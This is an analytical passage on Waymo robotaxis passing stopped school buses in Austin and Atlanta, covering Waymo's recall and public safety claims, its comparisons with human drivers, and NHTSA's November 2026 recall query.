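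The two cities may also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to detection. Where fewer children take the bus, a robotaxi encounters fewer stopped buses, and in states with looser rules for multi-lane roads, some of the same passes would be legal. Waymo had also been in Austin and Atlanta for less time than in Phoenix or San Francisco. But the recall covered every car running the affected software, in all of Waymo's cities, so it would be surprising if the fault had appeared in only two of them.

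Los Angeles Unified's answer is some evidence that passes were rare there. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the district has cameras and had searched the footage, which Blad does not report. The districts that did not reply to her provide almost no evidence, because a district might ignore a reporter's email if it had no cases, had never checked, or preferred not to discuss the matter.

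The lack of reports from other cities is stronger evidence that no collisions happened there than that no Waymo passed a stopped school bus. Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, so a collision beside a school bus in Phoenix or Miami would probably have been reported to NHTSA even if the bus had no camera. Those rules do not cover a pass in which nobody is hit. NHTSA did not limit its December 2025 request to Austin and Atlanta, so it may know of cases in other cities from Waymo's confidential figures.

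## Waymo's public statements and the comparison with human drivers

By spring 2026 Waymo had not published how often its cars passed stopped school buses, but it had twice told reporters that the cars performed better around school buses than human drivers.

### What Waymo said, December 2025 to March 2026

On 4 December 2025, the day before Waymo announced its recall, ABC News published an interview with Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo director of product management (McCarthy, 2025, *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation*). Nihalani said that people should not expect perfection and that Waymo's fixes had made school bus incidents "much less likely". He also said that "just operating safely isn't enough", because the cars have to follow the rules of the road. Waymo's later statements mostly omit this distinction between avoiding crashes and obeying the law.

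Waymo made two claims about the November update when it announced the recall on 5 December. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had "meaningfully improved performance", which compares the cars only with their own earlier record. Axios reported a stronger claim, that the cars now did better than human drivers around stopped school buses. Neither report gives a failure rate for the cars or for human drivers. The only number in the statement by Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, was that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

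According to Waymo's recall filing, its Field Safety Committee began analysing the "comparative safety risk" of the defect on 30 October, and before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The filing does not give the results.

In mid-January 2026, after four more violations in Austin, Waymo was more cautious, telling Fox 7 Austin that it was "invested in demonstrating exceptional driving performance" around school buses that would exceed human drivers' performance. Koopman pointed out that a company can invest in a goal without having reached it. Waymo also said it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but did not say what it had measured or how large the improvement was.

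Waymo returned to the stronger claim on 23 January, the day the NTSB opened its investigation. Peña told KXAN that Waymo was confident its safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", according to Blad. As support, he said that the incidents had involved no collisions and that the cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. That gives a rough idea of how often the cars meet school buses, but he did not say how many of those encounters ended in an illegal pass, or whether a pass that hit nobody counted as safe.

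Peña testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 4 February. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) reported that Waymo's vehicles had 10 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have over the same mileage, and 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The document does not mention school buses. In it, Peña called on Congress to set national rules for autonomous vehicles and described Waymo's safety record as transparent.

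Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, asked what safeguards Waymo had added since the incidents in Austin. In his answer, as reported in CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*, Peña said Waymo was evaluating every event and had already changed its software. He again mentioned the thousands of weekly encounters but did not repeat the claim that the cars were better than people around school buses. The Verge noted that he did not commit to keeping the cars away from school buses while the work continued. Waymo had already refused Austin ISD's request for a pause.

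Peña also cited Waymo's approval process as evidence of safety. He told the senators that the Safety Board must approve every software update before it reaches the road, according to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026). The board consists of Peña, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives. If it approves every update, it approved the August 2025 release that introduced the fault, although a strict process should still reduce the number of faults.

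Waymo's press office did not reply when Education Week asked about the cars' failure to stop for school buses, and The Verge got no response to repeated requests. In March, when The Texas Tribune reported that Waymo had received 25 tickets, the company's statement praised emergency workers and promised "continuous learning". It did not discuss buses, possibly because the article was mainly about a Waymo car that had blocked an ambulance.

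### Pedestrian crashes are the wrong measure

A low rate of pedestrian injuries is a safety benefit, but it is weak evidence that a car obeys a school bus's signals, because nearly all illegal passes end without anyone being hit, whether a human or software is driving.

The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services estimates from surveys that US drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, according to Blad. NHTSA told Fox 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023. That is fewer than four deaths a year, or roughly one for every 12 million illegal passes. Injuries are more common than deaths, but one would expect even careless human drivers to make a few dozen illegal passes without a collision. Peña's point that the Austin incidents involved no collisions therefore doesn't distinguish Waymo's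 cars from those drivers.

The figure of 12 times fewer crashes also covers all of Waymo's driving, and school bus encounters are a tiny part of that. A car could pass every stopped school bus it met and still have an excellent overall record with pedestrians.

The figure is also too old to measure the fix. Peña said it came from Waymo's first 127 million driverless miles. The fleet reached 100 million in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, so it would have reached 127 million around the start of November, before Waymo finished installing the update. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a more recent reduction of 95 per cent, compared with the 91 per cent that McCarthy reported in December. But these figures also count only crashes, so they leave out illegal passes that don't cause one.

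### One driver or 200

Assistant police chief Travis Pickford told Fox 7 Austin that Waymo's 24 violations were "a small drop in the bucket" compared with the more than 7,000 by all vehicles, but he preferred to compare how drivers respond to a ticket. About 98 per cent of the people who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. In March he told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning".

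The 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. It covers one semester, so someone who got a ticket in December had only a few weeks to get another. Second tickets would also be rare if nobody learned anything. Around 1 per cent of the area's drivers received a ticket that semester, so if drivers were ticketed at random, about 99 per cent of those who got one would avoid a second. Some people drive past school buses every day and are much more likely to get a ticket. Tickets may well have changed their behaviour, but the 98 per cent figure can't show that.

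The comparison with these drivers depends on whether Waymo's Austin fleet counts as one driver or as about 200, the number of cars Koopman gives. Counted as one driver, Waymo has 24 violations in five months. If those violations were spread at random over 200 cars, about 23 cars would have at least one, and only one or two of those would have a second. About 94 per cent of the ticketed cars would have only one violation, which is close to the figure for human drivers.

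Waymo's fleet is better counted as one driver when judging whether the company corrects its mistakes. The cars run the same software, so the company can learn from one car's ticket about a fault that the others probably share. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, made a similar argument at the Senate hearing, saying that the companies that develop and deploy autonomous vehicles "are the drivers". Pickford's complaint is therefore fair for the autumn and early winter, when violations continued after repeated warnings. It is less consistent with the district's March count, which had risen by only one since mid-January. A successful fix also improves every car at once, which a ticket cannot do for human drivers.

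Counting Waymo as one driver would be an unfair way to judge how dangerous its cars are. Two hundred cars meet far more school buses than any one person does, so they would commit more violations in total even if each drove better than the average human.

### Koopman's figures

Koopman treats Waymo as one driver when he writes that a person who passed buses dozens of times would eventually lose their licence, but he treats each car as a driver when he compares rates. He divides 24 violations by 200 cars to get 12 per cent, and says that for human drivers, passing school buses is "more like a 1% problem".

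He does not show how he gets the 1 per cent, but 7,000 violations among the area's roughly 700,000 residents would produce it. Not all residents drive, so violations per car are a better comparison with Waymo. Koopman puts ownership at about two cars per household. If the average household has 2.4 people, the area has about 580,000 cars, so the human rate is 1.2 violations per 100 cars and Waymo's is about 10 times as high.

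A robotaxi drives for much more of the day than a private car. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo had 2,000 vehicles, so at two million miles a week for the fleet, each drives about 1,000 miles a week. A private car driven 12,000 miles a year, which is typical in the US, covers about 230 miles a week. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from about 10 times to a little over twice.

Koopman's 24 violations also come mostly from before the fix was complete, while Waymo's January claim was about its current performance. Nineteen happened before Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November, including five during the rollout, and five happened afterwards. The incident of 14 January, which his count leaves out, brings the post-fix total to six by mid-January, or about 1.1 per school week, compared with about 1.4 for the whole period Koopman used. At that rate, Waymo's cars passed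 buses slightly less than twice as often per mile as other cars in Austin. Six incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison does not support Waymo's claim of "superior" performance.

Mileage is only a rough measure of how many school buses a car meets. Robotaxis carry passengers late at night and at weekends, when few school buses are out, whereas many private cars are on the road during the school run, which would make Waymo's record worse than the mileage comparison suggests. But Waymo's Austin cars drive all their miles in the city, while residents drive some of theirs on motorways or out of town, where Austin ISD's buses could not record them, and this would make Waymo's record better than the comparison suggests.

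### Violations per encounter

The fairest measure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses that end in an illegal pass. The example below uses the real violation counts, 24 by Waymo and about 7,000 by everyone, but *invented* numbers of encounters. It assumes 200 robotaxis, 90 school days, and five million encounters between other drivers and stopped buses.

| Invented assumption | Waymo encounters | Waymo violations per 1,000 encounters | Other drivers' violations per 1,000 encounters |
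|---|---|---|---|
| Each robotaxi meets one stopped bus a week | 3,600 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Each robotaxi meets one every school day | 18,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Each robotaxi meets two every school day | 36,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

In the first case, Waymo's cars are nearly five times as likely as other drivers to pass a stopped bus. In the second they are about equally likely, and in the third they are half as likely. All three cases use Koopman's rate of 12 violations per 100 cars.

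Peña's "thousands" of weekly encounters suggests that the true number lies between the first two cases. Waymo had about 3,000 cars nationally, so 200 cars in Austin would be about one in 15. If "thousands" means 3,000 to 9,000 and Austin had a proportional share, its robotaxis met 200 to 600 stopped buses a week, or one to three per car. That would be about two to seven violations per 1,000 encounters. Austin may have more than its share, since cities differ in how many children take the bus. Without a reliable count of other drivers' encounters, even an exact figure for Waymo would not show whether its robotaxis or human drivers did better.

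### The national estimate as a comparison

Waymo compares much better with human drivers if the human rate comes from the survey estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year instead of the Austin tickets. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so the estimate works out to about 13 illegal passes per million miles. Waymo's 24 violations in Austin, over 21 weeks at 1,000 miles per car, come to about six per million. By this measure, its cars passed stopped buses less than half as often as human drivers, even though most of the violations came before the fix.

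But the same calculation for private cars in Austin, using the 7,000 violations, gives only about 2.5 per million miles, roughly a fifth of the national average. Differences in what the two methods count probably explain more of the gap than better driving in Austin does. Human reviewers have checked every Austin ticket, while a survey estimate may include passes that the reviewers would have rejected or the cameras missed. The national figure would also be higher if roads elsewhere have more bus stops per mile.

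Comparing Waymo's tickets with a survey of human drivers would be misleading. Austin's tickets are a better basis because the same cameras recorded both groups and the same reviewers judged them. The choice matters for Waymo's claim because the company compares favourably with human drivers on the national estimate but not on the local tickets. The recall filing does not specify which rates for human drivers the Safety Board reviewed.

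### What Waymo would have to publish

To support its claim, Waymo would need to publish how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered, by city and software version. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters per vehicle in December 2025, so Waymo had an obvious reason to prepare this figure. Waymo would also need to define an encounter, because a car that is third in a queue behind a bus can hardly pass it, and including many such cases would make the failure rate look lower.

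Waymo would then need to count every illegal pass it knew of, including those that led to no ticket, such as the one its own monitoring found in September 2025. The company later said it had received no citations since March 2026, but a count of citations leaves out passes of buses without cameras. For each pass, it would help to know whether children were present, how fast the car was going and whether a remote agent had given it advice.

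The hardest part of the comparison is measuring how often human drivers pass stopped school buses on the same streets at the same hours. Waymo could collect this data with its own cars. Peña told the Senate committee that each has about 29 cameras, so a robotaxi waiting for a school bus can record whether other drivers stop. On East Oltorf Street in January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. This method would have its own bias, because a waiting robotaxi blocks some of the drivers behind it, but Waymo could count only vehicles with a clear lane.

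If human drivers illegally passed one school bus in every 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars did better. According to Peña, the fleet encounters that many buses in a week or two. If its cars committed a few violations, Waymo would need more encounters, but it could still have enough data within a couple of months.

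NHTSA also asked Waymo for its internal analyses of these incidents, the measures it used and its conclusions. That request would cover the comparison the Field Safety Committee began in October, so Waymo may already have given the agency the evidence behind its claim. If Waymo published the analysis, outsiders could check which human drivers it compared its robotaxis with and whether it measured illegal passes or only crash risk.

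The disclosure rules discussed in Congress in February might not have produced these figures. Peña proposed a national repository for data such as crashes and miles driven. According to CBS News, a bill championed by Senator Edward Markey would require companies to report miles, injuries and unplanned stops. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would add only to the miles reported. Peña also testified that manufacturers should have to document evidence of safe performance in "important driving competencies", which could include stopping for school buses if Congress or NHTSA listed it.

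## The federal recall query of November 2026 and Waymo's reply

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on Friday 6 November 2026 and announced it the following Monday. It closed PE25013, the preliminary evaluation it had begun after the Atlanta incident, and replaced it with the query. The agency aims to finish preliminary evaluations in eight months, but that one lasted almost 13. The query may well run past its target of about July 2027 too. NHTSA is separately investigating the Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January.

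### What NHTSA found and what it will examine

The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, 172 fewer than the recall did, probably because some cars have since left service. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, says the 2,895 vehicles are nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns. In October, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to quintuple its fleet to 20,000, which also implies a fleet of about 4,000. The other 1,100 or so cars presumably run a newer generation of the system. The query does not cover those cars and would not cover most of the ones Waymo plans to add.

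According to Bot Mutiny, an unsigned blog that read NHTSA's opening document in full, the agency wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or a stop arm out. It wrote that "a majority" of the incidents identified during the preliminary evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will now assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

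Neither task requires NHTSA to explain the incidents from before the fix. At least seven of Austin's first 19 violations are not among the citations that Waymo linked to the recalled defect, and some of the cars in those 19 videos never stopped. The preliminary evaluation could have explained the earlier incidents, but it is now closed, and NHTSA may return to them only if the later incidents turn out to have the same cause.

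Several news reports made the finding unclear. St-Pierre wrote that the *most recent* incidents had mostly happened after the fix, which would be true almost by definition. The Reuters story in Claims Journal gave the finding correctly, but its only local figures were 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. A reader could easily mistake these for the evidence that the fix had failed, but all 25 happened before it was complete.

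International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) also gave the figure of 19. It opened with the 12 January incident, in which a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. That incident did happen after the fix, but the article mistakenly places the car behind the bus. The car was coming from the opposite direction.

### Comparison with the public count

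The known cases do not show a majority after the fix:

| District | Up to 17 November 2025 | After 17 November 2025 | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 7 | 3 |

Austin had seven later incidents, one on 1 December, three more that month, and one each on 12 January, 14 January and 25 March. Even if all three undated Atlanta cases came after the fix, the public record would include 25 incidents from before the fix was complete and 10 from afterwards.

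For a majority of the incidents to fall after the fix, NHTSA would need at least 26 later ones, compared with those 25 earlier ones. At most 10 later incidents are public, so at least 16 would have to be unpublished. If the three Atlanta cases happened before the fix and the district found them late, there would be 28 public incidents from before the fix and seven from after it, and at least 22 later incidents would have to be unpublished. These numbers are inferences from the public record and assume that NHTSA counted every public case. If NHTSA also had unpublished reports from before the fix, it would need even more from after it.

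Waymo is the most likely source of unpublished reports. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's summary lists eight traffic citations from Austin ISD under "other" incidents and marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. The agency would have had to withhold the total too, because anyone could have subtracted the public reports from it to estimate Waymo's count.

Waymo can find passes through its own monitoring that lead to no citation, as it did in September 2025. Because its fleet encounters thousands of school buses a week, 16 to 22 such passes across all its cities in a year would not be surprising.

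NHTSA must also have received reports after Waymo replied to its first information request. That request covered the three years ending on 3 December 2025, 16 days after the fix was complete. A majority of the incidents could hardly have happened in those 16 days.

NHTSA may instead have left out many of the earlier cases. Bot Mutiny could not explain why the agency listed eight Austin citations when Reuters reported 19 violations. Perhaps the eight are Austin's later tickets, since the district is known to have had seven incidents after the fix and an eighth may not have become public. If NHTSA counted only those eight and Atlanta's first six cases, eight of the 14 cases, a majority, would have come after the fix, even without any unpublished reports from Waymo.

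This is less likely. NHTSA knew about the 19 violations that Austin ISD's lawyers counted, because it published their letter. It would also be odd to call fourteen incidents "a large number" when newspapers had already reported more than twice as many.

### A majority is not a rate

The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after the fix was longer. Austin's 19 violations happened in about 13 weeks of school, while about 35 weeks of school passed between the fix and the opening of NHTSA's query. If the cars had passed buses at just over a third of the old rate during those 35 weeks, there would have been as many incidents after the fix as before it.

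Waymo's fleet and service areas also grew during 2026, so its cars probably met more school buses each week. If so, the improvement per encounter was larger than the improvement in the weekly numbers.

But NHTSA's count may end well before November. If it ended in March 2026, the period after the fix would include only about 15 weeks of school, not much more than the 13 before it. A majority of incidents after the fix would then suggest that the weekly rate had hardly fallen. The date of the last incident counted is therefore almost as important as the total, and neither is public.

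Waymo could also have become better at detecting incidents. After a federal investigation and a recall, it had strong reason to search its records more carefully. A more careful search could raise the number of later incidents found even if the cars had improved, unless Waymo searched its older records the same way.

The finding is still evidence against the remedy. If the remedy had kept cars from passing stopped school buses, there would have been few or no later incidents, however long NHTSA kept counting. The seven in Austin alone show that it did not prevent them all, and NHTSA's finding makes it likely that the problem was larger than the public record suggests.

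### "No citations since March"

Waymo did not dispute NHTSA's finding, but replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The reply implies that citations continued until March, four months after the company finished installing the fix.

The 25 March incident does not contradict the statement, because "since March" most naturally means from April onwards. Austin police had counted 25 tickets by 9 March, so one for the 25 March incident would have been the 26th ticket and perhaps the last. If police did not confirm and mail that ticket until April, the statement would be slightly wrong, unless Waymo was counting by incident date.

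Waymo's claim covers a little over seven months, but more than a third of that time was summer break, when few school buses run. That leaves about 20 weeks of school, roughly eight in spring and 12 in autumn. Between the fix and mid-January, Austin recorded about 1.1 incidents a week, a rate that would produce about 22 over those 20 weeks. If Austin's cameras and police review were working as before, chance can't explain a total of zero.

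However, the improvement may have come much earlier than March. Austin had only one known incident from 15 January to the end of March, a period with about 10 weeks of school. At that rate, the next 20 weeks would bring two incidents on average, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of none. Waymo's claim is therefore good evidence that its Austin cars did better than in the previous autumn, but weak evidence that they improved further after March.

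The claim is much weaker outside Austin, because a pass that no camera records rarely leads to a citation. Austin's system depends on a 2015 city ordinance, according to an article in School Transportation News. The article recommends that every district record the license plates of cars that pass its buses, and notes that BusPatrol charges districts nothing up front because fines pay for the cameras.

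By June 2026, Waymo cars were also driving visitors around Nashville, as a photograph in International Business Times shows. A lack of citations there would be little evidence that the cars stop for school buses unless the city's buses have cameras.

Waymo has not said whether its claim includes the notices of violation that Atlanta police send by post. A pass in October might not yet have led to a citation by 9 November, because reviewing footage takes time.

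How reassuring Waymo's reply is depends on where NHTSA's later incidents came from, which Waymo knows. If Waymo alone recorded at least 16 of them, then citations missed most of the known passes after the fix, and many more could have happened since March despite the lack of citations. If NHTSA instead counted mainly Austin's tickets, citations are a fair measure, at least for Austin.

Austin ISD could check part of the claim by publishing its current total. The last total it gave is from 9 March. Bot Mutiny wrote that it could not verify Waymo's statement and had not seen the district's records.

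### The school year that began in August 2026

*Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026) reported on 17 August that city leaders were asking drivers to take care before Austin ISD's first day of classes. There seems to be no public report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, in Austin or elsewhere, between that day and early December 2026, or in April or May.

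The lack of reports from Austin is some evidence that there were no new cases there. Unlike a year earlier, the district knew to look for Waymo cars, and after repeatedly requesting a pause it had a strong reason to publicise any new case. The NTSB was also still investigating there.

Elsewhere, the lack of news reports means little, for the same reasons that a lack of citations does. If newsrooms could overlook Atlanta's three added cases for more than nine months, they could have missed other cases.

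Waymo's largest service change that autumn was a temporary suspension of driverless freeway rides in all markets, which was unrelated to school buses. Weaver (2026), in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, reported on 18 November that the company acted after two traffic incidents led California regulators to intervene. Waymo had refused a narrower request from Austin ISD to keep its cars off the road at certain hours in one city. Freeways are easier to avoid than school buses because their locations are fixed. But the suspension shows that Waymo can stop one kind of driving everywhere at once, either by its own choice or under pressure from a regulator with power over its permits.

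The suspension could also increase the number of school bus incidents, because cars that can't use freeways have to make the same trips on ordinary streets, where they will meet more stopped buses. If reports increase in the winter of 2026, part of the increase may come from this rather than from a change in how the cars respond to buses.

### What the query can lead to

NHTSA opened the recall query to determine whether the fix failed, and no answer was public by early December 2026. The agency could find the remedy adequate and close the case. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch noted that the agency could otherwise press Waymo for a new or expanded recall. Waymo could also file a recall before NHTSA reaches a conclusion, as it did in December 2025.

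The outcome will depend largely on the causes NHTSA finds. If updated cars still had the defect described in Waymo's filing, the remedy did not do the one thing Waymo said it did. If the cars instead recognised the bus's signals too late, the recall was too narrow, and Waymo would probably have to report a second defect.

The incident of 12 January is harder to classify because a person gave the car the wrong answer. NHTSA could treat this as one employee's mistake, or as a vehicle defect on the grounds that Waymo designed the software to request an answer and act on it. The second view seems more reasonable, since the next agent to make the same mistake would send another car past a bus. It would also give NHTSA a way to regulate remote assistance, which has no federal standards.

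Waymo's software updates also complicate the recall query. St-Pierre reports that the company promised to answer NHTSA's questions and said it wanted to keep discussing how recalls should work for self-driving software, which a company can keep updating. The recall system was designed for one-time repairs, in which a workshop replaces a part and an investigator can later test whether the new part works. Waymo's cars have received other software since November 2025, so the version NHTSA is asking about may no longer be running on any of them.

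Waymo could argue that this makes the query pointless, because children's safety depends on how the cars behave now. If the current software does stop for school buses, that is a reasonable argument against ordering another repair, but a weak one for closing the case without an answer. If the November update was inadequate and a later one solved the problem, Waymo corrected a safety defect without reporting the correction as a recall, and the public record still lists the wrong remedy. NHTSA would then have to decide which of its frequent updates a company must report, and how soon.
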